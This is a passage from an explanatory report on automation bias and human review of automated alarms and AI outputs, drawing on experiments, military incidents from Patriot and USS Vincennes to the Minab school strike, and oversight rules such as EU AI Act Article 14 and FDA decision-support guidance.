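Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that people rated physicians lower for rejecting standard advice than for accepting it, but about the same for rejecting or accepting non-standard advice. Those comparisons vary both the dose and whether the AI supported it, so comparing physicians who gave the same dose isolates the AI's effect better. American adults rated physicians about 0.4 points higher when the AI supported the dose they gave, whether or not it was standard. Among German physicians, the AI's support clearly made a difference only for the non-standard dose, and among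 German adults only for the standard one.

It's unclear whether a difference of half a point on a seven-point scale would change a verdict. The case also involved choosing a dose, not responding to an alarm, and Tacconelli and colleagues warn that judgments could differ under time pressure. A jury might more readily forgive a dispatcher who had ten seconds to weigh an alert than an oncologist who had a week, but these experiments didn't test that.

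### Human review, automatic action or deferral

An organisation can respond to an alarm by having a person review it, letting the machine act by itself, or holding the item until someone has time to examine it properly. The best choice depends on how likely a target is, how serious each error is and how good the reviewer is.

Medicine has long used two thresholds for a three-way choice of this kind. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives one probability below which a physician should neither test nor treat, and a higher one above which the physician should treat without testing. Between the two, the physician should test first. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) similarly has the machine decide cases with very low or very high scores and people review those in the middle. The framework assumes that reviewers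 are always right, so it overstates the benefit of review.

Suppose that a ten-second look at a flagged X-ray image costs 1 unit, a needless search of a bag costs 20 and a missed weapon costs 10,000. When the scanner raises an alarm at its original setting, the bag contains a weapon with a probability of 1.8%. The airport can then expect these costs for each alarm:

| Response to the alarm | Expected cost |
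|---|---|
| Ignore it | 177 |
| Open the bag without reviewing the image | 20 |
| Review by an operator who confirms 95% of true alarms | 11 |
| Review by a hurried operator who confirms 85% | 29 |

Both operators in the table also wrongly confirm 5% of false alarms. Careful review is the best choice, but hurried review is worse than opening every flagged bag. Hurried review avoids many needless searches, but the 15% of flagged weapons it misses cost more than those searches would have.

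The same costs determine the whole range of probabilities in which review is worthwhile:

| Reviewer | Review is the best choice when the probability of a target is |
|---|---|
| Always right | 0.01% to 95% |
| Confirms 95% of true alarms | 0.02% to 3.5% |
| Hurried, confirms 85% | 0.02% to 1.2% |
| Hurried, but a needless action costs as much as a miss | 5.6% to 86% |

The airport should let a bag through if the probability of a weapon is below the range, and staff should open it without asking the operator if the probability is above the range. A perfect reviewer should check nearly every bag, but if the reviewer makes mistakes, it is better to open bags automatically even at quite low probabilities, because opening a bag needlessly does much less harm than missing a weapon. The last row describes a decision closer to firing a missile, where acting wrongly is as bad as failing to act. In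 that situation, even a hurried reviewer is worth having for most cases.

The numbers are invented, and the airport may not have enough staff to open every flagged bag. But the example shows that poor review is not necessarily safer than no review.

Deferral suits decisions that can wait. It avoids the errors of a hurried operator, but its main drawback is delay, which may be trivial for a suitcase and fatal for someone in cardiac arrest. Engineers use the term "reject option" for a rule that lets a machine decline to decide, following work by C. K. Chow from 1957 and 1970. *Removable Defects* (2026) draws on this work to argue that the threshold for passing a case to someone else should move as the stakes change. For instance, if an airport receives a credible bomb threat, it should be able to make its scanner refer more bags without buying a new scanner.

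A machine's confidence is not always a good guide to which cases it should refer to a human. *Removable Defects* cites a proof by Cortes and colleagues that, if the machine can use only a limited set of decision rules, the best cases to refer are not simply those in which its confidence is low. A scanner may report high confidence on a kind of image it has never handled well. A separate check, such as one for blurred images, could refer these cases whatever the scanner's confidence.

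*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better, and adding the AI raised it by 0.46 when the person was better.

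One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for two tasks, each with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People who tried to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. People who classified pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either could do alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

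Later evidence has not settled the matter. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the agents may have made errors that nobody noticed.

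The newer analysis excludes simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so it provides little evidence about alarms like the scanner's. Comparing teams with "the better of the two" is also a little unfair to them. When a person and an AI are about equally good, chance will put one ahead in any given experiment, and the team is then compared with the luckier score.

Neither average justifies removing people from work where one error is far worse than the other. Many of the experiments in the 2024 analysis measured overall accuracy, which counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. A reviewer who causes ten needless searches but finds one more bomb lowers accuracy but is still worth employing. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly argue that people may be worth keeping for high-stakes decisions if they prevent rare but very serious errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average.

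They also suggest giving people and AI different parts of a task. In over 95% of the systems they studied in 2024, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, and only three experiments assigned separate subtasks in advance. Those three showed a small average gain over the better of the person or the AI working alone, but the gain could have been due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, teams that divided the work did better than teams that didn't, but the teams may have differed in other ways.

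## What happened in real operations when people had little time to check?

The airport calculations assume that a reviewer confirms 85% or 95% of true alarms. Nobody has such figures for missile crews or target planners, but several military incidents show what people in those jobs did when they had wrong information and little time. The systems in the older cases, like the one Petrov used, were not AI in today's sense.

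### Patriot crews and friendly aircraft

Patriot, the US Army's air defence system, uses radar to find aircraft and missiles and guides interceptor missiles to those it classifies as threats. In semi-automatic mode, the software identifies and ranks threats, and a person must approve each attack. In automatic mode, the system fires unless a person stops it.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, review three friendly fire incidents involving Patriot during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In two of them, the system misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In the third, someone mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system. Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the incidents, so a person approved an attack on a wrongly identified aircraft, which is a commission error that the approval step exists to prevent.

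The Army had given its Patriot crews little reason to hesitate. Its 2002 guidance made automatic mode the default and described the time for decisions about ballistic missiles as very limited. Patriot had also done well in the 1991 Gulf War. Critics said that crews trained with rote drills instead of practising judgment. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system in 2005 and blamed a chain of human and machine failures, including displays, software and operating rules that didn't suit the mission.

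A false alarm about a fast threat can create its own time pressure. A crew has good reason to act quickly against a ballistic missile, but it relies on the software to identify the object as one. If the software mistakes an aircraft for a missile, the crew will think it has only seconds to act and, fearing it will be too late, will be less likely to make the check that would reveal the mistake.

The crew's check also wasn't very independent of the software. Someone who identifies a radar track by hand considers its location, speed, electronic emissions and reply to an electronic query called IFF ("identification friend or foe"). According to Kahn and colleagues, the software uses the same four things. If a friendly aircraft's IFF reply doesn't arrive, both the person and the software lack that clue.

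### What the crew of USS Vincennes reported

Aegis, the US Navy's counterpart to Patriot, can also fire by itself. The Navy has preferred to leave decisions to people, and several qualified sailors help identify each track. In 1988, the crew of USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian fighter and shot it down, killing nearly 300 people.

Accounts of what Aegis showed differ. Kahn and colleagues write that the system correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. A descending fighter could be starting an attack, so the report seemed to justify firing.

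The crew had reasons to expect an attack. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels, intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, a year earlier. Suppose the crew thought beforehand that the aircraft was 90% likely to be hostile. Radar data nine times more likely to come from an airliner than from a fighter would lower that only to 50%, and a crew that feared for its ship might still fire.

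This calculation can explain why a crew would doubt a correct display, but not why it would report a descent when the display showed a climb. If that version of events is right, the crew seems to have missed the system's output rather than considered and rejected it, much as the radiologists looked straight at the gorilla without noticing it. Telling such a crew to trust the system more would achieve little, because the sailors may have believed they were reporting what it showed.

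In a 1991 training manual, three years after the shoot-down, the Navy warned sailors that IFF equipment might not be working properly and advised them to get as many air units as possible to look at an unidentified contact. If time was short and no correct reply came, they had to assume the contact was an enemy. This rule, set in advance, protected the ship from a missed attack but put friendly or civilian aircraft with faulty equipment at risk.

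### Five minutes without a cease-fire order

A missing reply is strong evidence of an enemy only if friendly aircraft nearly always reply. If 99% of friendly aircraft reply and enemies never do, an enemy is 100 times as likely to be silent as a friendly aircraft. If a fault blocks half of the friendly replies, an enemy is only about twice as likely to be silent. A crew that doesn't know about the fault will treat silence as much stronger evidence than it is.

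Something similar contributed to the loss of an American jet in December 2024, when the warship USS Gettysburg was defending against drones and missiles from the Houthi movement in Yemen. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes what Navy investigators found. Link 16, a data link that units use to share information about nearby aircraft, had been down for about three hours that evening. People wrongly expected Link 16 and IFF (identification friend or foe) to be working properly. Observers on the Gettysburg also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Two American Super Hornet fighters were tagged "unknown" instead of "friendly", and the ship targeted both and shot one down.

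The carrier strike group's legal officer saw friendly markings on a track that others had identified as an enemy cruise missile. Then a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us." According to the investigation quoted by Air Force Times, word of possible friendly fire spread, but the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

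These warnings may have come too late for the first jet. But they were better evidence than participants got in most of the experiments, because they came from outside the faulty identification process and one came from the people under fire. The delay suggests that noticing an error isn't enough if the person who notices it can't stop the action and the person who can stop it doesn't respond.

### A chatbot's error in an ordinary intelligence report

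In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN revealed the incident in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

The public account comes from CNN's unnamed sources. Four said the military moved to intercept the ship, and two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, according to the news agency Report (2026), which relayed the story. Two sources also said military aircraft were already in the air. Officials looked more closely at the intelligence only just before the operation, found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and called it off. One source said the report "almost started a war", which is one person's judgment of what might have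 followed. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* notes that the Pentagon and the analyst's command didn't respond to CNN's questions.

According to the same accounts, an analyst with a special operations command in Hawaii examined information about the ship using a chatbot, which combined public sources with secret intercepted signals. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which officials treated like any other.

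It is still unclear what the chatbot did wrong. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, points out that CNN's story doesn't show exactly how the analyst used AI to reach the conclusion, or how officials discovered the error. CNN also couldn't establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The chatbot may have misread a correct document, made something up, or repeated a mistake in one of its sources. Reading the original document would catch the first two errors but perhaps not the third.

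Keating calls the incident an apparent textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, although we don't know what the analyst checked. It doesn't fit the officials who planned the boarding, because they apparently learned about the AI only at the end, and people can't put too much trust in an AI they don't know about. The officials trusted a familiar kind of report, and the second use of AI may have made this worse, since a standard format suggests that someone has done the standard work.

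Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI existed. She said AI makes it easier to be confident and harder to see where the information came from.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

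The Minab school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and American databases still listed it as a military site. But The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* reports that satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings for years. An internet search could also have found the school.

The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that one analyst noticed the change and flagged it in 2019 in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated the database, and the images they used were reportedly seven years old.

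Sources disagree about how much AI contributed. In March, former officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed the people who had built the target list (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). These sources said the military used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites already on a list.

In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation gave Bloomberg an account with a different emphasis. They said some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

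These accounts are compatible, since some people may have left the record out of date and others may have assumed that software would detect the error. The September sources probably knew more because they had taken part in the investigation, but they were also anonymous. The published reporting doesn't establish that an AI chose the school as a target.

If the September account is right, the staff relied too much on the lack of a warning, taking it to mean that the intelligence was current. The lack of a warning is informative only when a system is checking for the problem, and Palantir's reply implies that Maven did not have that task.

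### Why checking the output misses an error in the input

A reviewer who checks a proposed target only against the record won't learn whether the record is still accurate. A target built from a seven-year-old record will pass that check even if the site has since changed. The software can be working as intended, the coordinates can be right, and the old photograph can match the old description because both date from before the change.

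More reviewers don't help if they all consult the same record. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets have out-of-date records, and the reviewers, who see nothing else, approve 99% of the targets whether the record is sound or not:

| What reviewers compare the target with | Sound targets approved (of 990) | Out-of-date targets approved (of 10) | Share of approved targets that are out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
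| The existing record | 980 | 10 | 1.0% |
| New images, which reveal 8 of the 10 changes | 980 | 2 | 0.2% |

The first review left the share of out-of-date targets unchanged at 1%. However carefully the reviewers work, they cannot tell these targets from current ones, so their d′ for this error is 0.

Once the chatbot's conclusion about the Chinese ship became a normal report, the officers who planned the boarding received it as fact. They could check whether the plan suited the reported cargo, but to find the error they had to ask how the report was produced. Reports and target records would be easier to check if they gave the date and source of each fact.

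Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Palantir also built tools that recheck the underlying intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target. Such a tool could help a great deal if it compares old records with new images or public maps. But it is another detector, with its own misses and false alarms. If staff stop checking dates because the tool is supposed to do it, they may again put too much trust in the absence of a warning.

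### Approval in large numbers

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming assault had left less time to finalise the targets, and that cuts to civilian-protection staff had also contributed.

Staff may have had time to check the school. Albergotti's sources say that people normally review such targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If comparing one site with recent images and public listings took half an hour, 1,000 sites would take 500 hours, which about 21 people could do in two days of 12-hour shifts. The half hour is an invented figure, but a building doesn't move. Unlike a missile crew facing an unexpected radar track, staff could have spread the work over the years the building was on the list.

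There is also an optional procedure, called target vetting, that tests the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone started it for these strikes.

The Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* reported that, early in the Gaza war, Israeli military personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" when a system called Lavender identified suspected Hamas members, despite evidence that the system was wrong as much as 10% of the time. Others have challenged this reporting.

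If the 10% figure is correct, accepting every AI identification would mean 100 wrong targets in every 1,000. Under the rule that weighs each error's harm by its probability, an attack at 90% certainty makes sense only if killing a wrongly identified person is less than nine times as bad as sparing a real target. This calculation leaves out harm to anyone else in the building.

### What the cases share, and what disasters can't teach

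| Case | Time available | What people were told | Evidence they could compare it with | Who could have stopped the action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | Army guidance stressed speed | Coalition aircraft were threats | Mostly the same data that the software used | The crew | Three people died |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Short, during a battle at sea | The crew reported a descending military aircraft | Aegis data on a climbing civilian aircraft, in one account | The crew | Nearly 300 people died |
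| Gettysburg, 2024 | Almost five minutes without a cease-fire order | A track was an enemy cruise missile | Friendly markings and a radio call | The battle watch captain, among others | One American jet lost |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Until just before the boarding | The ship carried parts for nuclear weapons | The material behind the report | The analyst and the officials who received the report | Operation stopped |
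| Minab, 2026 | Years for the record, perhaps 24 to 48 hours for the last review | The site was military | Recent images, public listings and a 2019 note | Analysts, reviewers and commanders | More than 150 people died |

In most of these cases, evidence of the error existed, but the person making the decision didn't receive it or didn't take it in. The rushed decision was also often the last step in a longer process. Hours before the Gettysburg fired, someone could have noticed that the data link was down and warned everyone to treat missing identifications with care. Even if an organisation can't give a crew more time when a missile may be on its way, it can check the crew's equipment and records beforehand.

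The cases give much weaker evidence about how often such failures happen, or which habits cause them. Suppose investigators found that operators had approved the system's choice within ten seconds in 90% of friendly fire incidents. They would also need to know how often operators approve correct attacks that quickly. If that figure is also 90%, quick approval doesn't distinguish the failures from the successes. Inquiries don't provide this comparison because nobody investigates attacks that went well.

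For the same reason, the record doesn't show whether the Army or the Navy had the better approach. Kahn and colleagues find that the Army tended to rely on the system and the Navy on the person, and that neither approach prevented a disaster. The Navy shot down one of its own jets a month after they published. Ranking the two approaches would require knowing how many tracks each service handled, how hard they were to identify and how many real attacks each service stopped.

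In all five cases, people misidentified a target. None involves an operator who trusted a system's lack of an alarm while a real attack got through, or who dismissed a true alarm. This probably reflects which errors leave clear evidence more than which are common. Investigators of a wrongful shoot-down have a wreck, a recording and someone who gave an order, whereas after a missed attack people may blame the enemy's skill, and nobody may ask whether an operator had stopped looking because the system showed no threat.

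Near misses could fill part of this gap, because they show how errors are caught as well as how they get through. The Chinese ship is the only near miss among the five cases, and it became public only because people talked to journalists. Learning why officials rechecked that report would be more useful than another account of why people usually don't.

Officials say the Pentagon's investigation of the Minab strike has been all but complete for several months, but advisers to the Defence Secretary intend to hold the report back until after the November 2026 elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times. Even after such a well-known disaster, other organisations that use similar software may wait a long time to learn from the full findings.

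## What do laws and military rules require of the person who checks?

The European Union's AI Act, American guidance on medical software and an international declaration on military AI all mention automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated systems. Most such rules require a capable or trained person to oversee the system, but few deal with how much time that person has.

### The EU's AI Act

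Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes software for sorting emergency calls. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended up to 27 July 2026. Providers, the companies that supply these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The table compares the abilities that overseers must have with what the evidence suggests a person can do in about ten seconds per case:

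| Overseers must be able to | With about ten seconds per case |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect malfunctions | Training can cover known limits, but one person may not notice a gradual breakdown |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Possible, but awareness alone may not prevent errors |
| Interpret the output correctly | Possible with a simple display, such as a frame around an object |
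| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Possible if the evidence against it is easy to see |
| Stop the system safely | Quick, but operators then get no alarms at all |

These requirements work better for false alarms than for misses. An operator can override an alarm, but has nothing to override when the AI produces no message about a target. Article 14 also describes automation bias as relying too much on a system's "output", which certainly includes a message that says "clear", but it is less obvious that it includes the absence of a message.

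The EU AI Act imposes only a modest duty concerning automation bias. Providers must enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to over-rely on a system's output, and a provider could argue that a warning in the manual is enough. But even the fuller training that Skitka and colleagues tested didn't reduce omission errors, in which people miss problems that the system fails to flag.

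Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. That support could include enough time to check, but neither article sets a minimum time. Article 14 does require oversight measures to match the system's risks and context of use, so a regulator could argue that four seconds per case is not enough for a person overseeing a dangerous system.

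A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as software that recognises faces in camera footage. Before an organisation acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm it. Suppose such a system reports 1,000 matches, of which 50 are wrong, and each checker rejects 60% of wrong matches and 5% of right ones:

| Who must confirm the match | Wrong matches accepted (of 50) | Right matches rejected (of 950) |
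|---|---|---|
| One person | 20 | 48 |
| Two people whose errors are independent | 8 | 93 |
| Two people, the second of whom copies the first | 20 | 48 |

The rule reduces false positives but also rejects more true matches. That trade-off makes sense if wrongly stopping someone is the worse error. The rule doesn't help when the system fails to recognise someone, because there is no match to verify. It also helps only if the second person really checks, which is hard to ensure when a queue is waiting.

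The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. This is a large exception, because police and border guards are among the most likely to use these systems and to be short of time.

No part of Article 14 applies yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but this year's Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification and emergency calls. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI under Annex I, which covers products that already have their own EU safety laws.

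### Urgent decisions in American medical guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which legally include some software that advises doctors. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), FDA guidance issued on 29 January, explains which software is not a device. Such software must meet four criteria, the fourth of which is that it must let health professionals review the basis of a recommendation for themselves, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

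Software for a critical, time-sensitive decision fails this criterion, because the user probably won't have time for such a review. The FDA links this to automation bias, which it says leads to errors of both commission and omission. It says the bias increases in urgent situations because people have too little time to consider other information.

The distinction can turn on how soon someone must act. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from ordinary medical information can escape device regulation, but similar software that predicts a heart attack or other cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours can't. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, also counts as a device, even if the software uses only information from the patient's record. (Software that analyses X-rays and other medical images is a device anyway, however much time the doctor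 has.)

The FDA's claim that urgency increases automation bias is stronger than the mixed experimental evidence supports, and its guidance cites only one paper for the claim, from 2004. The rule doesn't depend on the claim, though, because a doctor with too little time to review a recommendation can't be counted on to catch errors, biased or not.

The AI Act and the FDA guidance therefore treat a lack of time differently. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to make human oversight possible and treats the person's check as one of the safeguards. Under the FDA guidance, a shortage of time is a reason to doubt that safeguard and to regulate the software itself more closely. That seems the better response to a four-second decision, but the guidance is not legally binding, and it doesn't give doctors more time or require anyone to measure how many of an alarm's errors they catch.

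It comes close to such a test in one place. Developers who want to show that their software meets the fourth criterion may need to run usability tests, which could reveal whether doctors can really review a recommendation. But these tests concern software for non-urgent decisions, which doctors are best able to check.

The National Law Review reports that the FDA removed most of the language under which urgent software automatically failed the third criterion, which concerns whether software supports a professional's judgment or directs it. The FDA now puts more emphasis on whether the professional has time to review the advice. The change rarely affects the result, because software that fails any one of the four criteria is a device.

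### Rules for weapons

The AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes. The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

In a 2018 paper for talks at the United Nations (UN), the US government explained that the "appropriate" level of human judgment can differ between weapons and situations, and that human judgment doesn't require manual control of the weapon. A commander might exercise it hours before the weapon fires, by deciding where and when it may do so. The policy therefore doesn't guarantee that someone will check every target.

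The directive also normally requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before the department develops and fields it. But it exempts some supervised systems, including those that defend a base or a crewed ship against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other objects. Supervisors have the least time to notice a mistake during such attacks. The exemption is understandable, because waiting for a person could let a missile hit, but safety then depends even more on testing and on the limits that commanders set beforehand.

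*DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) explains that commanders and operators must also use these weapons with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. "Appropriate care" is hard to define for someone who has seconds to check a target against the same radar data that the software used.

These rules may soon change. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year thereafter, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, but it is unclear whether the department has issued the update. A Senate committee has also endorsed a draft law that would require the department to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment", as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. The law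 would give that phrase more legal force but would not define it more precisely.

US targeting doctrine, which guides how forces choose what to attack, is moving towards less direct human control. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* carries a Bloomberg report on a revision approved in April 2026. The revision describes current systems as ones in which a person initiates actions, and future systems as ones in which AI initiates actions while a person monitors them. It also advises caution about relying too much on AI output without human control, according to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the report. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

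Moving operators from approving attacks to monitoring them changes what happens to targets they don't have time to check. Suppose a system selects 1,000 targets, 50 of them wrongly. Operators judge 700 correctly but run out of time to check the other 300, of which 15 are wrong. If the system needs approval to fire, it attacks none of the 300, which spares the 15 wrong targets but also the 285 real ones. If it fires unless someone objects, it attacks all 300, including the 15 wrong ones.

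International rules on military AI mostly rely on training. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is not legally binding. Countries that endorse it agree that people who use military AI or approve its use should have enough training to understand its abilities and limits, make judgments that fit the context, and reduce the risk of automation bias.

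This is a sensible aim, but either a lecture or a week of practice on the system's mistakes could count as training. In the life-support experiments, people who practised on one kind of error could still be misled by another. A stronger rule would require practice on both false alarms and misses, at the speed of real operations.

Drafts in the UN talks on autonomous weapons have also included measures to reduce automation bias among operators, but governments have yet to agree on a final text. In November 2026, countries gave a group of experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the countries hadn't agreed to negotiate a binding instrument immediately.

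### Do the rules expect too much of people?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight the policies require. He also thinks the policies can do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms.

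The experiments support a weaker version of this criticism. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment caught most of the planted misses but few of the planted false alarms. Under a law that requires "a radiologist" to check the AI, both tasks would count as equally safe. Green's second point is harder to test, because we would need to know which systems governments would have rejected if they couldn't promise human oversight.

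In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator takes the blame, even if they had little power to prevent the failure. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which is designed to crumple in a crash, but while that protects the driver, a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

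Oversight rules could make it more likely that operators will be blamed when an AI system causes harm. It will matter how closely the person overseeing the system followed the instructions, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*. An operator told to "verify each alarm" but given three seconds for each would have trouble showing that they did. Jurors have also judged radiologists more harshly for overruling an AI that was right.

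Elish uses detailed cases, which show how blame can shift to operators but not how often it does. The official review of the Patriot incidents is a partial counterexample, because it didn't put all the blame on people.

One reply to both critics is that there are reasons to involve a person besides catching errors. A machine can't stand trial or explain itself to a victim's family, and the law of war places its duties on people and states. People may also recognise a situation that the designers never imagined, as Petrov seems to have done.

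This is a good reason to keep someone responsible, but it needn't be the operator who has four seconds to check. A commander who knows a system's error rates and decides where to use it has time to think, and can fairly answer for that decision. So can the officials who bought it or decided how many people would check its alarms. An operator should answer for ignoring clear evidence of an error, but not for missing evidence that the display didn't show or that nobody could have examined in time.

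### Requiring proof that the check works

Green suggests that, instead of simply removing people, an agency should have to justify its use of an algorithm and show evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would be able to review the justification and evidence before the agency goes ahead. This would put the burden of proof on the agency instead of the operator.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers what proof of compliance might look like under the AI Act, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure how well oversight works. A checklist can establish that an operator attended a course and has a button to overrule the AI, but not that the operator presses it at the right time.

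A rule based on results could require a team to reject at least 80% of false alarms and confirm at least 95% of true ones, at its normal working speed. The rule needs both figures because a team could meet the first by rejecting everything. If people also have to catch misses, the rule needs a third figure for the targets they find without an alarm. An organisation could collect the data by planting errors in exercises or, where that is safe, in ordinary work.

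The test has to include enough planted false alarms to show whether a team meets the 80% standard. If a team rejects 18 of 20, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%, so it may still fall short. If it rejects 90 of 100, the range narrows to about 83% to 94%, which is entirely above the standard. The organisation would also have to repeat the test after every major update to the AI.

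If a rule required organisations to test operators with planted errors, an organisation could pass by planting obvious ones, so someone independent should choose them. Small hospitals may not be able to afford the tests. Armed forces would have to test people in exercises, where they may be more alert than in a war, so a high score would be weaker evidence than a low one. If operators can't catch planted errors even when they expect a test, a regulator has good reason not to count their approval as a safeguard.
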